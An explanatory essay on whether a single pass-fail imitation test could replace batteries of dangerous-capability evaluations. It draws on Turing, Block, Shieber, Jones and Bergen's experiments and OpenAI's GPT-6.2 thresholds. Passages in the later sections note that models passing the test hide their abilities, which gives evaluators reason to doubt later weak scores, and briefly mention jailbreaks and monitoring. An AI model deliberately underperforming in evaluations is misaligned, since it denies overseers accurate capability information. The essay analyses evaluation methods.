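# Can one pass-fail test stand in for a multi-part battery of AI capability tests?

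## What are the two kinds of test, and what would it mean for one to replace the other?

Before a company releases a new AI model, it tests what the model can do, and the results help decide which safeguards the model gets. Two kinds of test could inform that decision. The older is the imitation test, also called the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The machine passes or fails. The other is a battery, a set of tests that each measure a different ability. Testers report each result separately before combining any of them. Developers and government institutes now use batteries to look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack.

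In November 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to release two new models: GPT-6.2 Astra, its model for the most complex projects, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company tightened its default limits on risky cybersecurity requests because its own tests had shown that the models help to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI conceded that the limits get in the way of some legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than the earlier GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. Suppose someone at the company had proposed replacing the twenty or so tests behind such a decision with a single yes-or-no test, and adding safeguards only if the answer was yes.

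The single test would be a pass-fail proxy, meaning a yes-or-no test that people use in place of a fuller measurement that is slower, more expensive or harder to carry out. The best-known candidate is the Turing test.

### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) judged the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In its first form, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally over a teleprinter between two rooms, so that the players' voices would not give them away. Then a machine takes the man's part. In the version most people now have in mind, a judge talks to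 one human and one machine, knows that one is a machine, and has to pick out the human.

The judge may raise almost any subject but, Turing writes, "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a player can boast of strength or heroism without having to prove it. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but it fits his assumption that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. The game tests resemblance to a person, so a machine that added instantly and without error would give itself away.

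Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when the machine is in the game as when the game is played between a man and a woman. He attached no percentage or time limit to it. The numbers people usually quote come from a later passage, where he forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* both separate the forecast from the criterion. The encyclopedia entry treats the percentage, the duration and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test.

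The choice of scoring method can decide whether a machine passes. A machine's win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks it as the human. Judges who guessed at random would give it a win rate of 50%, but Turing's forecast requires only 30%. A machine with a win rate of 35% would therefore meet the forecast while falling well short of chance. Whether it met Turing's own criterion would depend on how often judges err in the man-woman game, which experimenters would have to measure. The machine would pass if judges erred in 30% of those games and fail if they erred in 45%. Commentators have adopted all three ways of scoring, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and Turing never specified how many games a machine must play.

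In 2014 this confusion produced headlines. A program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and claims followed that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was too small to support even the claim that the program had met the forecast, and points out that a program called PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges back in 1991. (Language models have since done much better in larger experiments; in one that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games.)

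Turing seems not to have regarded the 70% mark as the final goal. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), he described a variant in which a jury questions one hidden player at a time. He predicted that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Two years earlier, he had predicted that a machine would reach the five-minute milestone in about fifty years. He may have grown more pessimistic, but more likely he had two different achievements in mind.

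Turing's game was also a replacement, but it was easier to defend than the shortcut at OpenAI. Turing had no accepted measurement of thinking to compare it with, so nobody could show that the game's answer differed from the answer to the question it replaced. A company that already has twenty test results can compare them with the result of the single test.

### What a battery gives back

A battery's output is a row of findings. OpenAI publishes its rows in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany its models. For the GPT-5.6 family, which came before GPT-6, OpenAI decided to treat all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found none of them High in AI self-improvement, the ability to contribute to building better AI. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the corresponding verdicts for the two newer models.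 Side by side they look like this:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

"High" and "Critical" are capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply certain safeguards. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or carry out novel attacks from start to finish given only a high-level goal. Each developer sets its own thresholds and may change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has one for the automation of AI research and another for novel biological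 and chemical weapons, and the company had updated both since its previous report.

Every cell of the table is based on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of evaluations for the High biological threshold and another for the Critical one, with further groups for cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialised life-science model, lists eight tests under biology and chemistry alone, including one on virology troubleshooting and one on predicting a protein's function.

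So a battery also ends in a handful of yes-or-no verdicts, which people have to derive from the scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a rival model, thezvi calls Anthropic's judgements at the margin "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold. This is a fair complaint, and it explains much of the appeal of a pass-fail proxy, whose pass mark everyone can know in advance. But separate verdicts gave thezvi something more definite to dispute than one overall grade would have. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the second biology threshold but rejected the company's finding on a threat model for AI autonomy.

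The tests in a battery differ in how much of a task they cover. A component test covers one step or skill within a larger task. Infobae describes one in which the model attacks recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, and succeeds if it gets the target computer to run instructions of the attacker's choosing. A real intruder would still have most of the work to do after that step. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and the older GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%.

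A model passes an end-to-end test only by completing the whole task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building one, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. It expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Some tests fall in between. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one from the firm Sequitur Research that follows a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms and measures how much of it the model can carry out alone.

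### What a result allows one to conclude

A model's score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a system's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a system look less able than it is. Safeguards can have the same effect, because a model that refuses a request scores no better than one that cannot fulfil it. The AI Security Institute therefore tested versions of OpenAI's models without the guardrails of the public release. SecureBio, an outside group, examined Astra's biological abilities before launch using several variants of the same underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards. Some answers differed between variants. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with OpenAI's external filters off, that rarely refused requests for help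 in evading screening, and an updated version that refused every such request.

A pass therefore supports a firmer conclusion than a failure does. Twelve break-ins out of twelve rule in the ability to break into that network, meaning they show that it is present. To rule the ability out, testers would have to show that it is absent, but a string of failures may mean only that they did not find the prompt or tool that would have drawn it out. Engadget notes that the AI Security Institute presented even its successful runs as a minimum, with the models' upper limits still unknown. Full batteries have the same problem. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model is 217 pages long, yet thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company's summary could not rule out various thresholds. A yes-or-no test has no way to record that result.

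Turing thought that doing well in his game was sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but set it aside because he thought it need not trouble anyone once a machine plays well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a machine that would fail for a reason unrelated to intelligence. The machine has scruples about lying, and the judge asks whether it is a machine.

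Even a clean success shows that a model has an ability only if the test measures that ability. The degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure is called construct validity. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology and grades the accuracy and novelty of what it produces. In the passage that Turner reproduces, the company calls this a "useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. It may be a useful proxy, but confirming that takes more than the score. It takes evidence that models which do well on these problems also do well at the creative work that worries OpenAI. A battery therefore relies on proxies too, but each stands in for one ability, while a single pass-fail test would have to stand in for all of them.

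### Two claims that a single test might support

People want a single test for one of two purposes, and they often shift between the two. The first is to support a claim about general capability, that a system can handle most of the intellectual work a person can. The second is to support a claim about safety, that a system has or lacks a particular capability that could cause severe harm.

Two imaginary systems show how the claims differ. The first converses fluently about gossip, poetry and simple arithmetic but cannot write a working exploit. The second can only break into computer networks, and it says it is a machine when asked. The first passes the imitation test and the second fails within a minute. If passing is evidence of general capability, the test plausibly ranked them correctly. But a developer who used the same results to allot safeguards would put them on the harmless system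 and release the dangerous one without them.

A test aimed directly at danger can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, yet OpenAI had classed it as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. If Zero Energy had existed at the time and been the only test, with failure meaning no extra safeguards, OpenAI would have released the model without protections it thought necessary in two areas, one of which has nothing to do with networks. A harder test would be worse. Infobae reports that in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke a fully protected target. A test built only from those challenges would therefore have cleared GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level.

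Whether one test can replace a battery therefore depends on the decision it informs. The replacement is valid for a given decision if the pass-fail result would lead to the same safeguards as the full set of results, across the range of models the developer is likely to encounter. Otherwise, a dangerous model may get too few safeguards, or a harmless one may get restrictions that hinder legitimate users, as OpenAI's limits have hindered security researchers.

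Whether one test is enough depends on the decision it informs, as the two GPT-6.2 models illustrate. If OpenAI had only needed to decide whether to tighten its cybersecurity limits, the answer would have been the same for both models, and one good cybersecurity test might have been enough. But the company also had to decide how closely to monitor Astra inside its own research environments. Before expanding Astra's internal use, it improved the isolation of those environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, the capability most relevant to such work, and Sol had not, although their scores on the browser exploits differed by only three percentage points.

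## Why would anyone expect one conversation test to cover every ability?

Defenders of the imitation test consider it the broadest test there is because the judge chooses what to ask, even though its single format and single mark make it look much narrower than a battery. Turing thought question and answer suitable for introducing "almost any one" of the fields of human endeavour. His sample questions include a sum, a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and a chess problem. His rules would also let a judge ask about virology or software flaws, as the designers of batteries now do.

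### The judge can set any task

A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Why isn't there yet a paper in Nature or Science...* (2024), contains a short modern version of the argument. One commenter complains that people think the test is about understanding language, when it is really about everything people can do. Suppose people are good at some task X, and a judge can set X and read the answer in text. The judge can give X to both players, and if one does clearly worse, identify it as the machine. So a machine that no judge can identify must match people at every task that can be set and answered in text.

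A text-only test cannot measure some abilities that matter for safety. A judge can ask how to rescue a failed cell culture but cannot watch anyone handle a pipette. For abilities that can be tested in text, the argument is a good one. It implies that an ideal imitation test would contain the written part of any battery, because the judge could ask the battery's questions one after another.

A conversation test can miss an ability because a player can decline a task. In Turing's example, a player asked for a sonnet replies, "I never could write poetry." Most people would say something similar if asked to design an exploit, so that answer doesn't distinguish a machine from a person. A defender of the test can respond by choosing a human player who has the relevant expertise. If the machine has to pass for a virologist and the other player is a virologist, pleading ignorance of virology will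 expose it.

The argument's other weak point, which is harder to repair, is that it concerns every question a judge could ask, while a real test includes only some of them. To draw the broad conclusion from a real test, a tester needs some reason to think the machine would have done as well on the rest. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a conversation can provide that reason, mostly by considering an imaginary machine that has memorised its replies.

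### Could a machine pass from memory?

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a simple machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Its design starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a very large set but a finite one because English has a finite number of words. A large and clever team keeps the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores them. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence.

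This machine would hold up its end of any hour-long conversation, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. A judge could not expose it by asking about this week's news, since the programmers could have chosen to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, which no test of behaviour can settle. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) traces the idea to a remark Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made in 1956, before Block's paper.

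Block's complete machine would be as dangerous as an intelligent one, because anyone who asked it how to make a pathogen more transmissible would get the answer that a knowledgeable person could type. The worry for a tester is a partial version, which stores answers only to the questions judges usually ask.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that nobody could build it, because it would not fit in the universe. He uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. Each additional word then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 2⁵, or 32, so a machine prepared for every sequence of *n* words needs on the order of 2⁵ⁿ bits of storage.

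Shieber uses physics to estimate the largest possible store. If no bit can occupy a region less than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, a cubic metre holds at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume below 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The product is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Setting 2⁵ⁿ equal to 10²⁰⁰ makes 5*n* about 670, so the store is too small to cover a conversation of 140 words, which takes less than a minute at 200 spoken words a minute.

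The result hardly changes if the physics is wrong, because ten times as much storage adds less than one word. Shieber tries a universe that holds 10¹²⁰⁰ bits and still gets only 800 words. In a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), he recalculates the limit for the whole universe as 36.6 seconds. It falls to about 27 seconds if a signal from the farthest part of the store must arrive before the conversation ends. He also calculates the limit for a ball of storage one mile in radius, at a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre. The same arithmetic works for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen (2025) tested in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, if each of its 405 billion parameters uses 16 bits.

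| Store | Capacity in bits | Words before it runs out | Time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe, with 1,000 orders of magnitude to spare | 10¹²⁰⁰ | about 800 | 4 minutes |
| Universe, Shieber's estimate of 2007 | 10²⁰⁰ | under 140 | under 1 minute |
| Ball one mile in radius | about 2 × 10²⁸ | about 19 | 5.6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 6 × 10¹² | about 9 | 2.6 seconds |

Judges in an imitation test type their questions. At 40 words a minute, they would need three and a half minutes to type 140 words, but only half a minute to type 19. Even a short typed test is therefore long enough to defeat any lookup table that people could plausibly build. A language model that keeps up a conversation for five minutes is not retrieving its replies from a complete set of stored conversations.

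### What Shieber's proof establishes

The size argument shows that no machine can have an answer stored for everything, but a machine might still get lucky and meet a judge who asks only what it has stored. Shieber addresses this by borrowing the interactive proof from computer science, in which a checker convinces herself of a claim by putting random challenges to the person who makes it. Suppose he claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines differ in structure. She secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks him which it was. He can answer correctly every time if the networks differ, but if they have the same structure he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

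Shieber treats conversations as the challenges. He counts a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. He doesn't require all of them because people say odd things too. The tester draws *k* conversations at random, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. A machine without the general capacity passes with probability less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and around 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

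Shieber claims to have defeated Block's objection but leaves open that another argument might show that passing the test is insufficient for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that this kind of reply is unnecessary because the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, so there is no need to examine its inner processes. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) still describes memorisation as the best argument against tests like Turing's. If he is right, defeating it is a real achievement for the tests' defenders.

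However, the proof assumes that the tester draws conversations uniformly and independently from all possible ones, which no human judge does. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts to earlier answers could in theory learn faster than one who chooses at random. He also describes the opposite case, the "cooked demo", in which a judge keeps to subjects the machine was built to handle and learns nothing about the rest. The proof also assumes that the machine has no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two imitation tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

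The threshold of one half is more of a problem if the test is meant to replace a battery. A machine that replied sensibly in 80% of all possible conversations but failed in every one about virology would pass Shieber's test, and by his definition it should. Raising the threshold to 99% would not help much, because conversations about virology are probably less than 1% of the total. His proof is about breadth, but a developer setting safeguards needs to know the machine's abilities in a few specific subjects. "Sensible" is also a weaker standard than "correct". Shieber uses it to mean whatever a judge would accept from a person, and a confident amateur's wrong answer about a laboratory protocol might well qualify.

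### Five minutes, two hours or a hundred

Shieber argues that even the largest possible store of memorised replies would run out within a minute of conversation. A five-minute test can therefore rule out memorisation, but it may still be too short to judge other abilities. A system that works out its replies can be good at short exchanges and poor at anything that takes longer, and a judge needs time to find that out.

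Jones and Bergen gave each participant five minutes to talk to a human and a machine at the same time. If the participant divides the time equally, each gets two and a half minutes, including the wait for replies. Researchers disagree about how demanding a test has to be. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) disputes another scholar's claim that nobody had yet run even a minimally serious version. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the psychologist Gary Marcus writes that fooling people for a few minutes "is not the measure of intelligence, and never was".

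In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on a much harder version, to settle a bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Kurzweil says one will. Their rules call for three judges and four candidates, one a computer and three of them human. Each judge interviews each candidate online for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. The computer has to clear two hurdles:

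- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

In two hours, a judge can teach a candidate the rules of an invented game and then play it, or return to an earlier answer and ask for the reasoning behind it. The second requirement guards against a machine that narrowly convinces two hesitant judges but seems odder than every human participant. The test is weak because three judges provide only three conversations with the machine, and Shieber's formula gives almost no assurance for so small a *k*. Each interview contains hundreds of exchanges, but they all come from one person with one set of interests.

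One commenter in the LessWrong discussion finds it plausible that a near-future system could pass a two-hour test and still need a paradigm shift to pass a 100-hour one. Another finds it plausible that a system able to withstand a few hours of close questioning by an expert would also do well on tasks that take a person years. They disagree about whether short tasks draw on the same abilities as long ones. Over 100 hours, a judge could assign an unfamiliar field, return each day with harder problems, and see whether the candidate builds on what it learned the day before. A two-hour test will miss any limits on this kind of learning that appear only later, but if any difficult problem reveals the ability to learn, the extra 98 hours add little. Neither commenter offers measurements, and the answer may well change from one generation of models to the next.

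Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, has proposed extending the test to several days and changing what the judge looks for. In his Turing-AGI Test, the judge designs a work experience and does not reveal it in advance. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. A poster on the company's forum welcomes the idea in *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test* but doubts that any such task can be truly new. Call-centre software follows familiar patterns, so a model could succeed by recombining patterns from its training data.

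That doubt matters if one wants to know whether the machine understands its work. It matters much less to a developer worried about misuse, because a model that could assemble an attack from familiar steps would be dangerous however it did so. Ng's proposal has a different drawback as a replacement for a battery. It is an end-to-end test that examines one job in depth, and each run takes days. A pass at call-centre work is good evidence about call-centre work, and perhaps about learning on the job in general, but it gives the judge no information about whether the machine can break into networks.

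### How good is the judge?

Extra time doesn't much help a judge who doesn't know how to use it. Block illustrates this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by spotting key words. If a user types that his father is afraid of everybody, the program may ask what else the thought of his father brings to mind. Its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block considered it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are.

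Defenders reply that ELIZA's users were not judges. One commenter on LessWrong says the users were not trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine, and would have exposed it at once if they had been. Another says the test is adversarial, meaning that the judge must be actively trying to tell the players apart and free to try anything that text allows. This seems right, and it means the argument that "the judge can ask for any task" applies only to judges who ask for difficult ones.

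Several people in the discussion thought that an expert judge could expose any 2024 model by choosing a task on which models were known to be weak, such as a puzzle about the positions of shapes. One weakness is enough to make a machine fail, however good it is at everything else, so we can infer little from a fail about its other abilities. These tricks also go out of date, since models have become far better at such puzzles since 2024. The result therefore depends on which tricks the judges know at the time, and a pass in one year may not mean the same as a pass in the next.

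### Three limits, and what a defender can say

Even a patient expert can test only a small sample of abilities. The defender replies that the machine must be ready for all of them because it can't predict which ones the judge will choose. How good this reply is depends on what the tester wants to learn. If the judge checks ten abilities at random from a list of 100, a machine that lacks 30 of them has only about a 2% chance of escaping notice, but a machine that lacks just one has a 90% chance. Random questions can therefore show efficiently that a system is broadly capable, but they are unreliable for finding out whether it has a particular ability. The defender can tell the judge to check the particular abilities that matter, with an expert in each and a human expert for comparison. That would work, but the judge would then be running a battery and discarding every result except the final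 verdict.

The test also can't measure how far a machine exceeds the human level, because the machine has to hide whatever it does better than a person, as in Turing's example of a sum answered slowly and wrongly. Defenders can accept this and reply that a pass still shows the machine is at least as good as the person it was compared with. They can raise that minimum by using stronger people, up to the best specialist in the field. A minimum may be enough for a claim about general capability, but it isn't enough for capability thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol fell on different sides of OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. Two models that can both pass for a competent security engineer would get the same mark in an imitation test, even if one of them could do in an hour what takes the engineer a month.

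Hiding abilities creates another problem. A system that passes has shown that it can judge what a person couldn't do and limit its own performance to match. If it gives a weak answer in a later evaluation, testers have one more reason to wonder whether the answer reflects a real limit.

The cognitive scientist Robert French, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), argued that the test detects something narrower than intelligence. He imagined islanders who know flight only from seagulls, and who decide that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. French thought the Turing test would likewise fail some intelligent candidates, because a judge can ask questions whose answers depend on having lived a human life. For example, a judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would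 be as the name of a breakfast cereal. People tend to agree that it would be terrible, though few could say why. People also recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread", and a judge who had measured this effect in volunteers could look for it in the candidates. French did not think that anyone could draw a clean line between such questions and ordinary ones, so a rule against them would not solve the problem.

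The usual reply is that French has shown only why an intelligent machine might fail. Shieber calls French's views on this "particularly trenchant" and still defends the claim that a pass is sufficient. The reply is logically correct, and Turing never claimed more than that a pass is sufficient. If anything, French's questions make a pass more impressive.

The reply is weaker if a developer means to act on fails as well as passes. A battery has to give useful information about models that do badly as well as those that do well, and French gives a reason to expect capable models to fail for causes unrelated to capability. In the LessWrong discussion, for example, one commenter reports that judges in an earlier experiment recognised GPT-4 mainly by its linguistic style. The commenter suspects that this style comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an eager, helpful assistant,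 and suggests testing the raw model with a prompt that presents the conversation as one between two humans. If that is right, a developer could turn a fail into a pass by changing the model's style, without improving its abilities in biology or cybersecurity.

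## What have AI systems that passed the imitation test shown?

If style alone can make a capable model fail, it might also help a model pass. The most thorough evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, the cognitive scientists who ran the five-minute games mentioned above. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they report those games in full, add a longer version, and conclude that at least three language models have now passed.

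The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. After each game, the judge gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. The software delayed each machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that an instant answer would not reveal the machine.

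The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with two sets of instructions. The shorter set included some recent news and told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The longer set added a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

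The five-minute version produced 1,023 games and the 15-minute version 396. The machines had these win rates:

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
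| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, over a real person, in 185 of 254 games. Students were better than online players at spotting each machine, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student most of the time.

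The 15-minute games, with 205 new online players, were a response to the complaint that five minutes is too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Because the models differ, we can't tell how much of the drop from GPT-4.5's 76% win rate to GPT-5's 59% came from the extra time. Llama is a better comparison because it played both versions with the same persona and against players from the same platform. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, so the extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little or not at all. Even with 15 minutes, they picked out the human in fewer than half of their games against Llama.

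### A 1960s program level with GPT-4o

ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%. Without a persona, even GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of players.

GPT-4o can write software and explain a laboratory method, and ELIZA can do neither. Almost any test in a battery would separate them, but these win rates alone give no reason to put more safeguards on one than the other.

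Some judges may have been careless, but many said they chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One found it sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare each player with their ideas of how people and machines behave. This would also explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than real people, since it only had to fit the judges' idea of a person better than the real person did. These ideas also change as people get used to chatbots.

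### What the judges asked

The case for a single conversation test assumes a judge who sets difficult tasks. These judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about such things as the player's job or what the player had done that day, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They simply asked whether the player was human in 19%. Questions about knowledge or reasoning, a category that included current events, came up in only 12%. (The same game could count under several headings.)

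If that 12% was the same for every machine, judges asked GPT-4.5 with its persona a question about knowledge or reasoning in about 30 of its 254 games. They also had little time for follow-up, since the median conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, or about four questions and four answers. GPT-4.5's wins are good evidence that it can chat like a person, but very weak evidence about what it knows. They provide almost no evidence about its knowledge of virology or software flaws, which these judges had no particular reason to ask about.

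The few judges who typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics helped or whether better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, possibly because models are trained on so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

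Judges explaining their verdicts cited linguistic style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Lack of knowledge was among the more reliable signs of a human. One judge picked the person who "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model therefore gains by hiding what it knows, as in Turing's example of the wrong sum. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, which he doesn't think is the kind of problem-solving Turing had in mind.

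Some scholars treat a pass as evidence of general intelligence, but Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have been the main thing that kept a machine from seeming human, so Turing expected judges to ask about chess and arithmetic. Computers are now better than people at both, and judges look for differences elsewhere. Jones and Bergen do not think any single test of intelligence could be decisive, and they would weigh a pass alongside other kinds of evidence.

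Jones and Bergen reject the charge that the models won by tricks alone. They argue that a machine can fail for a superficial reason, but to succeed it must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the judges were merely gullible, but passing only shows that the machine matched people at whatever the judges paid attention to. If they paid attention to tone and spelling, the right tone and spelling might be enough. The human players also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

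### How much the persona mattered

Instructing the models to adopt a persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. GPT-4.5 was the same model in both conditions, with the same knowledge of biology.

Jones and Bergen argue that using a persona prompt doesn't undermine the passes. Every AI system needs some instructions, including ELIZA, which consists entirely of rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being one. A developer could also train the persona into the model, which would make the prompt unnecessary. This argument is convincing on whether these systems can pass, but the persona's effect is harder to dismiss when judging how capable they are. Scores in a battery also depend on prompting, but there a better prompt brings out more of the ability being tested, whereas the persona prompt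 worked partly by getting the model to show less of its ability.

The models without a persona had also been told they were in a Turing test, but they still failed to work out how to behave. Bergen told UC San Diego that they could appear human but were not as good at figuring out what that required. A newer experiment suggests that models may now be able to work this out, at least when asked. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen described their planned test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the instructions. It invented a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, whose aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and told this character to forget details, dodge some questions and avoid lists. The experimenters added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, and the model fooled about half of its judges.

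### How a small experiment can produce a pass

Under Jones and Bergen's criterion, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. To check this, the experimenter supposes that the judges are guessing and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that the machine's win rate would be as low as the one observed or lower. If the p-value is below 5%, the machine has done significantly worse than chance and fails.

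GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 online games, or 42%. If the judges had guessed at random, it would have won 38 on average. The difference was not statistically significant (z = −1.37, p = 0.09), so the online judges had not distinguished the model from a human. With student judges it won 28% and clearly failed, which is why Jones and Bergen say it did not pass robustly.

If the online experiment had run to 300 games and the win rate had stayed at 42%, the machine would clearly have failed. Since z scales with the square root of the number of games, it would have been −1.37 × √(300/76), or about −2.7, giving a p-value of about 0.003. The verdict would have changed at around 110 games, even though the machine was just as easy to detect as before.

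The next table shows the lowest score that passes under this rule, for experiments of different sizes:

| Games | Fewest wins that pass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 76 | 31 | 41% |
| 300 | 136 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 474 | 47% |

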